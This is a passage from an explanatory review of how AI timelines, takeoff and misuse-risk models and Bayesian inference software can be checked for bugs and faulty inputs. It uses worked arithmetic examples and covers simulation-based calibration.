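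The paper's sampling and averaging choices are hard to defend if the headline figure is meant to be the probability of a catastrophe. The arithmetic mean is the right summary of the simulated forecasts for that purpose, and the evidence of correlated answers favours keeping each respondent's answers together. With both changes, the survey gives 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's original estimate. No choice of average can establish whether 42 forum readers are a good guide to the risk.

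## Large timelines and takeoff models: what has been checked

A reviewer can test the *AI 2027* simulation or Bates's spreadsheet with a page of arithmetic. Larger models are harder to test because their many parameters interact over decades of simulated time. These models forecast when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve afterwards, during what forecasters call the takeoff. Ajeya Cotra published the first influential model of this kind in 2020, Tom Davidson extended it in 2023, and AI Futures Project released its own in December 2025.

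### Biological anchors

Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a human-level AI with the computation that developers will be able to afford. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network of that size. The answer depends on what the AI is compared with, so she weighted several comparisons, called "anchors". She measured supply as effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the model, human-level AI arrives when effective compute reaches the training requirement, and her median arrival date was around 2050.

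That forecast now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one input, algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, or progress of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because the researchers had measured narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

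As a simple illustration of the effect, suppose human-level AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best AI of 2020, and effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, as Cotra assumed | 3.6 times a year | 22 |
| 68% a year, as in her main source | 4.7 times a year | 18 |
| 200% a year | 8.3 times a year | 13 |
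| 200% a year, with faster growth in computing power too | 10.7 times a year | 12 |

Cotra's model is more complicated and gives later dates, but the table supports Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to current forecasts. The disputed anchors mattered much less, since keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, hardly changes the result.

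Cotra published tools that let readers change her inputs. The retrospective mentions no coding error, but it covers her assumptions, not her code, so any such error would probably not appear in it.

### A ten-year correction to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also relies on effective compute, but it adds the effect of AI on AI research. Open Philanthropy, which published the report on it, describes the model as an economic simulation of software research, hardware research and spending on training. The model divides research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Automating more tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and allows more automation. The arrival date is when AI can do every task. Epoch AI, a research group, built a public interactive version.

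According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, some of Davidson's key parameter estimates were so far off that correcting them moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. The main correction was to how fast AI's inputs grow. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer figures, which had effective compute growing by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, and got 2030. The retrospective gives the original date as 2043, not about 2040.

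This change corrected a wrong input, not a bug, although the forecasters call it "fixing the error". Crox could make it by entering different numbers into the same program. Changing the inputs could not have fixed the *AI 2027* interpolation, because no choice of inputs replaces one formula with the other. A careful reviewer could have found the interpolation bug on the day of publication, whereas the evidence against Davidson's growth rates took time to accumulate.

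A wrong input can still shift a forecast more than a bug does. Correcting the inputs brought Davidson's forecast ten years closer, about thirteen times the nine-month delay from correcting the *AI 2027* bug. The gap is smaller in proportion to the forecasts. Davidson was looking 17 years ahead, so the correction cut the wait by more than half. The *AI 2027* median was only 28 months away, so correcting the bug lengthened the wait by about a third.

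### Why sensitivity analysis is not verification

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes the inputs and records how far the output moves. This helps show which inputs deserve more research, but the results depend on the range she tries. In the calculation above, varying algorithmic progress between 20% and 70% a year gives waits of 18 to 23 years, never close to 12. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most, yet her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident partly because it used fixed values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices.

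A wider range would not have helped with a bug in a simulation such as *AI 2027*'s, because every run uses the same program. The next table shows how long 60 months of progress would take at each end of Jurkovic's range for the current speed-up, with the other inputs the same as in the earlier hand calculation.

| Speed-up from AI in early 2025 | Published rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32.3 months | 43.2 months |
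| 30% | 29.4 months | 33.6 months |

Both columns look reasonable, and in both a larger speed-up brings an earlier arrival. But the current speed-up has an effect of only about three months in the published code, when the intended effect is almost ten months. A forecaster who trusted the published analysis would have concluded that this input was unimportant and needed no further research.

Sensitivity analysis, like other comparisons between runs, can reveal that an input has no effect or an effect in the wrong direction, but not that its effect is the wrong size.

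### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project bases its model on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The model extends the trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need and converts that horizon into a requirement for effective compute. It simulates the growth of computing power, staff and software at a leading company, with AI speeding up the work, until effective compute reaches the requirement. It then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can do all AI research and eventually becomes superintelligent. Like the *AI 2027* models, it uses Monte Carlo simulation.

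The forecasters had agreed with titotal that they should study simulated futures and backcasts more closely. The new model's interactive website lets visitors change the parameters and see how the simulation responds. When a reader asked which inputs were most influential, AI Futures Project pointed to five key parameters and a page of sensitivity analysis. The website makes black-box tests easy, but those tests could miss a bug whose effects look plausible.

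Backcasts also influenced the inputs. Lifland set the reduction per doubling at 8% instead of the 30% that his intuitions about very long tasks had suggested, partly because 30% fitted the past poorly. This is a sensible use of the historical record, but it makes that record a weaker test of the finished model.

The model expresses this input as a factor, so a reduction of 8% is 0.92, and 1 means that doublings never get easier. At 0.92, twenty doublings take about as much progress as ten at the initial rate. When Kokotajlo set the factor to 1 and kept his other inputs, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the factor at 1 and a shorter current doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. How much the factor matters therefore depends heavily on the current doubling time, which is also uncertain. An analysis that changes one input at a time can miss this dependence.

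AI Futures Project also compared the new model with the simpler of the *AI 2027* models. With median inputs and each doubling shorter than the last, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Less effect from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
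| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The interpolation bug accounts for half of the change in how quickly AI's help with research grows. The rest of the two years comes from a more pessimistic view of AI's usefulness before full automation and from diminishing returns to research. The forecasters say they had not realised that the old model left out diminishing returns. The code may have matched its written description, but nobody had consciously chosen to leave them out.

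### Corrections to the new model

In January 2026, nine days after releasing the model, AI Futures Project corrected two of its charts and the accompanying text. The correction moved the superhuman coder's arrival slightly later and made the takeoff a little slower. In its note, AI Futures Project wrote only that it had fixed "an issue", so readers cannot tell whether the mistake was in the model or only in the charts.

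A reader also noticed that Lifland's required time horizon was 125 years in the supplementary document and 130 on the website. AI Futures Project attributed this to rounding in the web app. The difference is about a twentieth of a doubling, which is too small to matter. But finding it required comparing the text with the program, which could also have caught larger errors in *AI 2027*.

The August 2026 update replaced an approximation that had become less accurate over time. The program had used the growth rate that researchers would achieve without AI when calculating how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires. As AI began to speed up their work, this understated how much effective compute had produced the observed progress.

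Suppose AI makes effective compute grow 20% faster than it otherwise would, and the time horizon doubles three times a year. The program assumes the slower growth produced those three doublings, then simulates the faster growth, which gives 3.6 doublings a year. It therefore predicts that ten doublings will take 33 months instead of 40. AI Futures Project lists the fix under "minor code changes" and doesn't give a figure for its effect, but confirms that the old method made predictions too early. A reviewer who accepted the approximation when AI's help was negligible would have had to check it again as that help grew, even if the code hadn't changed.

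### Agreement between three methods

The August update also gave the model two alternatives to time horizons. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the first with a calculation that can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. The online calculator, which the forecasters had an AI write, gives the same month.

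In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence that the date does not depend on one doubtful trend, but much weaker evidence that the code is correct. All three methods use the same simulation of computing power, staff and AI's help with research, so a bug in it could move all the dates in the same direction.

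Their inputs may not be fully independent either. The forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their estimates, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his inputs for it. If a bug makes a forecast too early and the forecaster then chooses more cautious inputs because the date looks wrong, the final date may seem reasonable even though both the code and the inputs are wrong.

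Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a similar worry about Cotra. One suggested that if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable date. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had little freedom because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader pointed out that in a later update, Cotra shortened her forecast by making about five other changes. This shows that she could have chosen differently, but it doesn't show that social pressure affected her choices.

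### How much forecasters rely on their models

Many forecasters publish one date from a model and another that includes their own judgement. Epoch AI warns that the output of its interactive timelines model does not represent the authors' overall views. Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the 2025 timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The team had not copied the forecast's results exactly into the scenario, partly because changing its dates would have taken a lot of work.

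In December 2025, the new model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes, unknown limitations and shortages of training data. He had allowed more for mistakes in the previous model and was glad he had, but he thought the new one was better tested and less likely to contain simple bugs. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

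By August 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast followed the model even more closely. He moved the date one month earlier because events were unfolding at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and became slightly more confident. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

A bug that moved the model's median by nine months would therefore move Kokotajlo's forecast by almost as much. It would probably do the same to Lifland's if he just added 18 months to the model's date. His allowance for mistakes makes his forecast later, so it would help if the bug had made the forecast too early but would add to the error if the bug had made it too late. The effect would be smaller for forecasters who combine the model with other evidence.

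### The November 2026 forecast

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI, which matches 2^0.8 = 1.74. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4.

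Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. After comparing several methods, the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
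|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in employees' own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

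The February date is based on a small part of the model's original distribution. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulated futures have a speed-up of 1.7 or more, so random error is larger than in the full sample. These futures also combine unusual inputs, which earlier tests may have barely covered. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They have started investigating why the model was wrong, but have not reached firm conclusions.

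A bug in the full model would not necessarily overturn the forecast of 2027, because most of the other methods give the same year. But the methods overlap. The straight-line extension of research taste is a simplified version of the full model, and the forecasters used the filtered runs to judge which of its inputs were plausible. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They name METR's estimate as the largest influence on their views, and do not use a fixed formula to derive the final forecast.

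They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The simple trends support this forecast less, since most of them stop at the Superhuman AI Researcher. The full model simulates what happens afterwards, so a bug in how it models the takeoff could affect this range more than the forecast for 2027.

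## Models of catastrophic misuse: networks filled with expert judgement

Models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people could do with AI's help. Few recorded cases are available to fit these models to, so modellers usually split an attack into steps, ask experts about each one and combine the answers by simulation. The best-documented examples are nine models of cyberattacks from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Most of these are costly crimes rather than catastrophes, but SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

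### From expert answers to expected harm

In each scenario, the expected harm per year is the number of attackers, times the number of attempts each makes, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given success in the one before. SaferAI first estimated a baseline without AI from historical data. It then asked how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a cybersecurity benchmark but nothing harder.

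Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five invented experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that such estimates are cheap enough to use widely and reproducible enough to audit.

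The program fits a distribution to each answer. In every run, it picks one expert at random, draws all the values from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. This keeps each expert's answers together, which Bates's spreadsheet did not do.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. Human experts and the language model both produced estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the experts' estimates of the increase were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

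### A network with three nodes

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show direct dependence between them. Each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, also proposes such networks for modelling cyber risk.

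Suppose a network has three nodes: whether an attacker has AI help, whether an intrusion succeeds, and whether it causes serious damage. Attackers have AI help in 50% of attempts. Intrusions succeed 30% of the time with help and 10% without. Half of the successful intrusions cause serious damage, and failed ones never do. The probability of damage is therefore

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 10%.

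To simulate the network, the program first draws whether the attacker has help, uses the result to choose a row of the intrusion table, and then draws whether there is an intrusion and whether there is damage. In 100,000 runs, about 10,000 should end in damage, and random error will rarely move the count by more than 200.

Now suppose the program reads the two rows of the intrusion table in the wrong order.

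| Output | Correct table | Rows swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of damage | 10% | 10% |
| With AI help | 15% | 5% |
| Without AI help | 5% | 15% |
| Share of damaging attacks that had AI help | 75% | 25% |

The swap leaves the total unchanged, so a longer simulation would not reveal the error. A reviewer can find it by running the program once with the first node fixed at "help" and once with it fixed at "no help". If attackers had help in 80% of attempts, the swap would change the total from 13% to 7%, but a reader without the hand calculation would find either figure believable.

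### When AI appears to reduce the risk

Comparing SaferAI's results with and without AI applies the same test. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The language model wrote that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which would be a real reason for expected harm to fall. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges it had been shown, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises.

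For quantities such as the number of attackers, the program uses a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the baseline runs from 5 to 80 with a most likely value of 10, the mean is 20.8. Suppose the language model estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16. The mean then falls by 42%, to 12, even though the most likely value has risen by 20%.

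Part of the apparent fall in risk comes from the way a language model expresses uncertainty. The code handles the answers as its authors specified, so this is not an implementation error. The same effect lowered individual factors in some scenarios where the total rose, so those increases may be too small. A reviewer could measure the effect by combining the new best guesses with the baseline's spread.

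The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. This is inconsistent, because its instructions stated that the imagined AI could solve every task up to the one named. The ranking of tasks by difficulty may partly explain this. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, though one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline and another gave the same answer for every task. A program could flag all of these answers before the simulation starts.

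### Wrong units and double counting

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for the language model. They describe probabilities as running from 0 to 100% but ask for the answer as a decimal such as 0.XX. A range check would catch an answer of 60, but not an answer of 1 meant as 1%, which the program would treat as 100%.

Averaging the experts' results can hide such a mistake. If nine experts agree but the program uses a probability that is 100 times too low for one expert at a single step, the mean harm falls by only 11%. A quantity that is 100 times too high for one expert multiplies the mean by 12. Calculating each expert's result separately reveals both errors.

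A fact can also enter the calculation twice. SaferAI assumes that about 30% of ransomware victims pay. The baseline table already includes this rate in the cost of ransoms, reducing an average payment of $550,000 to $165,000 per successful attack. The table for AI-assisted attacks lists a 34% chance of payment and a ransom of $627,000 separately. A reader who compared the two ransom figures might wrongly conclude that AI had almost quadrupled ransoms.

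If a program multiplied the $165,000 by the 30% chance of payment, it would count that chance twice. Adding $650,000 in recovery costs would then give baseline damage of about $700,000 per attack instead of $815,000. The ratio of harm with AI to baseline harm would be about 17% too high.

The published results allow a partial check. In the runs with late-2025 AI, annual harm from ransoms is 21% to 27% of annual harm from recovery costs at each of the three points that Murray and colleagues report. With the most likely input values, this ratio would be roughly 30% if the program applied the chance of payment once, 10% if it applied it twice and 89% if it left it out. These runs therefore seem to apply it once, correctly. The table does not include the baseline runs, where it would be easiest to count the chance of payment twice by mistake.

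### Correlated inputs and extreme draws

Within each run, SaferAI's program still draws the chosen expert's values independently of one another. Suppose there are either 5 or 15 criminal groups, each makes 100 or 300 attempts a year, and attempts succeed 4% or 12% of the time, with both values equally likely in every case. Independent draws give an average of

10 × 200 × 0.08 = 160 successful attacks a year.

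But all three values may depend on how useful AI turns out to be. If they are always high together or low together, the average is

(5 × 100 × 0.04 + 15 × 300 × 0.12) / 2 = 280.

Each input has the same distribution in both calculations, so checking the inputs one at a time cannot reveal the difference. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's own review of the field, criticizes published estimates for tending to overlook such dependencies.

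Dependence could also lower the estimate. A reader of SaferAI's post pointed out that profitable attacks would attract more attackers, but heavy losses would lead defenders to spend more on security. The authors agreed that this was a limitation, but said they had left these links out because experts would have to estimate even more parameters and might do so badly.

The mean can also depend heavily on a few runs. For ransomware attacks on small businesses with the AI of late 2025, the language model's estimates give a 5th percentile of $8.8 million a year and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion. A lognormal distribution with those percentiles has a median of about $124 million and a mean of about $450 million, and the top 5% of draws account for nearly half of the mean. The human experts' distribution was even more skewed.

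With 100,000 draws, random error in that mean would be about 1%. The larger problem is that the mean depends on the upper limits, which experts find hardest to judge. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, very damaging attacks separately, and the methodology paper warns that the current method probably underestimates the total risk when such attacks matter. The technical report mostly compares means, while the charts of damage in SaferAI's post show medians.

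### Checking the published example

Murray and colleagues published the baseline for the small-business ransomware scenario in enough detail to repeat the calculation. Multiplying the best guesses for the steps gives a 6.4% probability of success. With 10 groups, 200 attempts each and damage of $0.8 million per success, the expected harm is $102 million a year. Both results match the report.

One input is inconsistent with the rest. To estimate the number of attempts, the authors divided figures for successful attacks by a success probability. They used 10% and attributed it to their later analysis, but that analysis gives 6.4%. Using 6.4% throughout would raise one estimate from 350 attempts per group to about 550, and another from 400 to 625. Both would exceed the authors' 95th percentile of 500. They settled on 200 mainly because of a third estimate, 150, which did not use the 10%, so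 the effect on the final figure is unclear.

A reviewer should not expect multiplied best guesses to match the simulation. In the AI-assisted version, the most likely values for the steps multiply to about 11%, or 3.7% with the chance of payment included, while the most likely value of the simulated product is 1.6%. This difference does not indicate a bug, because the most likely value of a product of skewed quantities can be far from the product of their most likely values. Means are a better test for a single expert, because the mean of a product of independent values equals the product of their means, but the published table does not include means.

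The methodology paper also gives a wrong formula for the probability of an outcome that requires several steps. The formula raises each step's probability to the power of 1 if the step has occurred and 0 if it has not, then multiplies the results. Any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, so a missing step does not lower the result. With two steps at 50% each, the formula gives 25% if both have occurred and 100%, instead of zero, if neither has.

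This is probably only a reporting error, since the paper later gives the right formula for a chain of steps and the hand calculation agrees with it. But a second programmer who copied the incorrect version would introduce a bug, which a test with every step set to "failed" would immediately reveal.

### What reviewers and readers can check

To test one of SaferAI's human reviewers, Murray and colleagues planted errors in three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and rewrote the reasons given for them. They raised one probability from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered a third from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three, though he called the first two only "a little high". Together, the changes would have reduced the overall probability of success from 6.4% to 3.9%, and that result alone would hardly have looked suspicious.

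The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert who knew that some values might be false. The paper does not report how many of the genuine values he also questioned. The experiment tested only whether a person notices implausible inputs, so it could not have found a fault in the code that fits the distributions or runs the network.

SaferAI has released the code for the language-model estimator and said it would publish all nine completed models. Without the individual answers, the fitted distributions and the simulation code, outsiders cannot confirm that expected harm rises in seven scenarios, or find out how much of the fall in the other two comes from narrow ranges. SaferAI acknowledges that it has not compared the models with real incident data. It also acknowledges that the models hold defences constant and that the two benchmarks measure some of the steps poorly.

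Some researchers ask experts about the final risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. This approach leaves very little code to check, but it doesn't record which steps account for the increase.

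The reader who raised the problem of dependence thought that asking experts for the total directly would also be more accurate. He argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they really disagree about the structure of the model, which the modellers chose for them. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* replies that broad questions lead experts to imagine different scenarios, and favours using both methods. Asking the same experts both kinds of question would also help with verification. In Bates's survey, the two kinds of answer differed tenfold.

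## Simulation-based calibration: testing the software that fits a model

Most of the models discussed so far simulate forward from inputs that people chose. A program that fits a model to data is harder to check, because it estimates something nobody can observe directly, such as an AI agent's underlying success rate. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the true value herself and simulating a dataset from it, so that she knows what value the program should estimate.

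One simulated dataset is a weak test of a Bayesian program, because even a perfect 80% interval misses the true value one time in five. Simulation-based calibration repeats the test on many simulated datasets and checks that the intervals miss as often as they should. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) gave the method its present form in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*.

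### The procedure

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model, using that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated dataset and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat all of this hundreds or thousands of times and plot the ranks.

If the program is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, part of the manual for the popular Bayesian program Stan, introduces the idea by comparing it to checking that 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Checking the ranks tests intervals of every width at once. In a model with several parameters, the tester ranks each one separately.

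### Why the ranks must be uniform

Let θ be the true value and y the dataset simulated from it. The first two steps draw the pair from a joint distribution that can be written in two ways:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

The right-hand side describes drawing the dataset first and then θ from the posterior given that dataset. Both procedures produce pairs with the same distribution, so once the dataset is known, the true value is a draw from the posterior.

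A correct program takes its 99 draws from that same posterior. Together with the true value, they make 100 independent draws from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on. Each rank therefore has a probability of 1/100, or 1/(L + 1) with L draws. This is true for every dataset, so it is also true across all datasets.

The argument holds however complicated the model is and doesn't require the tester to know the correct posterior, but it assumes that no two values are equal. Where ties can occur, Modrák, Moon and colleagues choose at random among the tied positions (*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, 2022).

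### A variance used as a standard deviation

Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation, y, is θ plus normal noise with variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. But the programmer passes the variance, 0.5, to a function that expects a standard deviation. This mistake is easy to make because statisticians often describe a normal distribution by its variance, while Stan uses the standard deviation.

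The program's best guess, y/2, is still correct, so a tester who looked only at best guesses would find nothing wrong. The intervals are too narrow. The outer 10% of the program's posterior starts 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 from the middle, which is only 1.163 correct standard deviations. With Z for a standard normal variable, the probability that the true value lies in that region is

P(|Z| > 1.645/√2) = P(|Z| > 1.163) ≈ 24%.

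The true value would therefore fall in the outer 10% of ranks in about 24 of 100 simulated datasets, compared with 10, plus or minus three, for a correct program.

Talts and colleagues make the same mistake in an example that uses this model. They set the true value to 0, suppose that the observation is 2.1, and give the posterior a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This puts the true value more than two standard deviations from the mean, but with the correct standard deviation of 0.71 it is only 1.5 away. This is a reporting error that affects none of their software tests. Their conclusion that one dataset can make a correct program look wrong still holds, because 0 is outside the 80% interval even after the correction.

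Some test values would hide the bug. If the prior and the noise both had a variance of 2, the posterior variance and standard deviation would both be 1, and the faulty program would give the right answer. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, warn against "nice" numbers for this reason.

They also planted errors in working programs to see whether an earlier version of the test would find them. In one program, they set a variance to 5 instead of 5². Twenty simulated datasets, which took about a minute to run, were enough to find the error. Only the affected parameter and a ratio that contained it had extreme results, so the test also showed where to look. In a more complicated model of repeated blood measurements, the test found a cubed term that should have been squared and a prior that left out the correlations between parameters.

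### Reading the plots

How the ranks depart from uniformity is a clue to the error. The next table shows the percentage of true values in each fifth of the ranks for the same normal model.

| Program's posterior | Shape | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.71 | U | 28 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 28 |
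| Standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.71 | Hump | 12 | 24 | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Mean too high by 0.35 | Slope | 36 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

When the posterior is too narrow, the plot is U-shaped because the true value often falls near or beyond the posterior's edges. When it is too wide, the plot has a hump because the true value is usually near the middle. If the program's estimates are too high, most of its draws are above the true value, so low ranks are too common and the plot slopes downward. If the estimates are too low, the plot slopes upward.

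A correct program can also produce a roughly U-shaped histogram. Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw depends on the one before. Nearby draws are similar, so the true value tends to be above or below many of them at once, and the ranks pile up at both ends. Talts and colleagues reduce this effect by thinning the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one, so that those kept are nearly independent.

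Random error makes the plot uneven even when the software is correct, and a histogram can be misleading about how much unevenness is normal. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) plots one sample of 250 values twice. Every bar is within its 95% limits when the histogram has 20 bars, but some are outside them when it has 50. Each bar can cross its limits by chance, so with enough bars a few will.

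Their alternative is a curve that shows, for each point z between 0 and 1, the share of ranks in the lowest fraction z. If the program is correct and there are N datasets, the number of ranks below that point has a binomial distribution with N trials and probability z. This gives limits for one point, but the curve could cross them at any of many points. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore simulate thousands of uniform samples, record how extreme each curve gets, and set the limits so that 95% of the curves stay inside along their whole length. They then subtract the diagonal line expected for a perfectly uniform sample, which makes small departures easier to see.

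Across 250 datasets, a correct program should have 5% of its ranks in the lowest twentieth, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The program with the planted bug has about 12% there, so its curve leaves the band near the left end and, by symmetry, near the right end too. The curve can also show errors that are not visible in a histogram. When Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximate method on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram of 1,000 ranks looked fine, but the curve showed a slight excess of low ranks.

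### A validation method that needed a correction

The 2006 test by Cook and colleagues used quantiles instead of ranks. Each quantile is the share of posterior draws below the true value, and it is exactly uniform only if the number of draws is infinite. The test converted each quantile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, then added up the squares of these values. The planted bug roughly doubles the expected total, so the test would detect it almost three times in four with 20 datasets.

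The problem comes from quantiles of exactly 0 or 1, which convert to infinity. With 100 independent draws, a correct program produces one of these for about 2% of datasets, and a single one makes the total infinite. Cook and colleagues used 5,000 draws and 20 datasets. If the draws had been independent, the chance of an infinite total would have been less than 1% per parameter, which may be why the problem did not appear in their examples. They also did not account for how correlated draws affect the test.

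When Talts and colleagues applied the 2006 method to a simple regression that Stan fits very accurately, it indicated serious errors that did not exist. According to a blog post by one of them, *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), the project began when the team wanted to compare models in two Bayesian programs and kept getting bad results, even for models they knew to be correct. Gelman, who worked on both papers, published a correction to the first in 2017. Ranks remove the problem with 0 and 1 because the proof above holds for any number of draws. The flaw in the 2006 method mainly caused false alarms, so it was more likely to waste a tester's time than to make them miss a bug.

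### Geweke's test

An earlier test, from Geweke's *Getting it right* (2004), avoids fitting the model to hundreds of separate datasets. It compares two ways of simulating parameters and data together. The first draws a parameter from the prior and then simulates a dataset from that parameter. The second alternates between drawing a parameter from the program's posterior for the current dataset and replacing that dataset with a new one simulated from the parameter. If the program is correct, both methods sample the same joint distribution, so the average of any quantity should be the same under both. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

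In the normal model, the first method gives θ a variance of 1. If V is the variance of θ in the second method and s is the program's standard deviation, then after many steps

V = (V + 1)/4 + s², so V = (1 + 4s²)/3.

With the correct s² of 0.5, V is 1. With the planted bug, s² is 0.25 and V is 0.67. The average of θ is 0 in both cases, so the tester would find the bug by comparing the averages of θ² but not by comparing the averages of θ.

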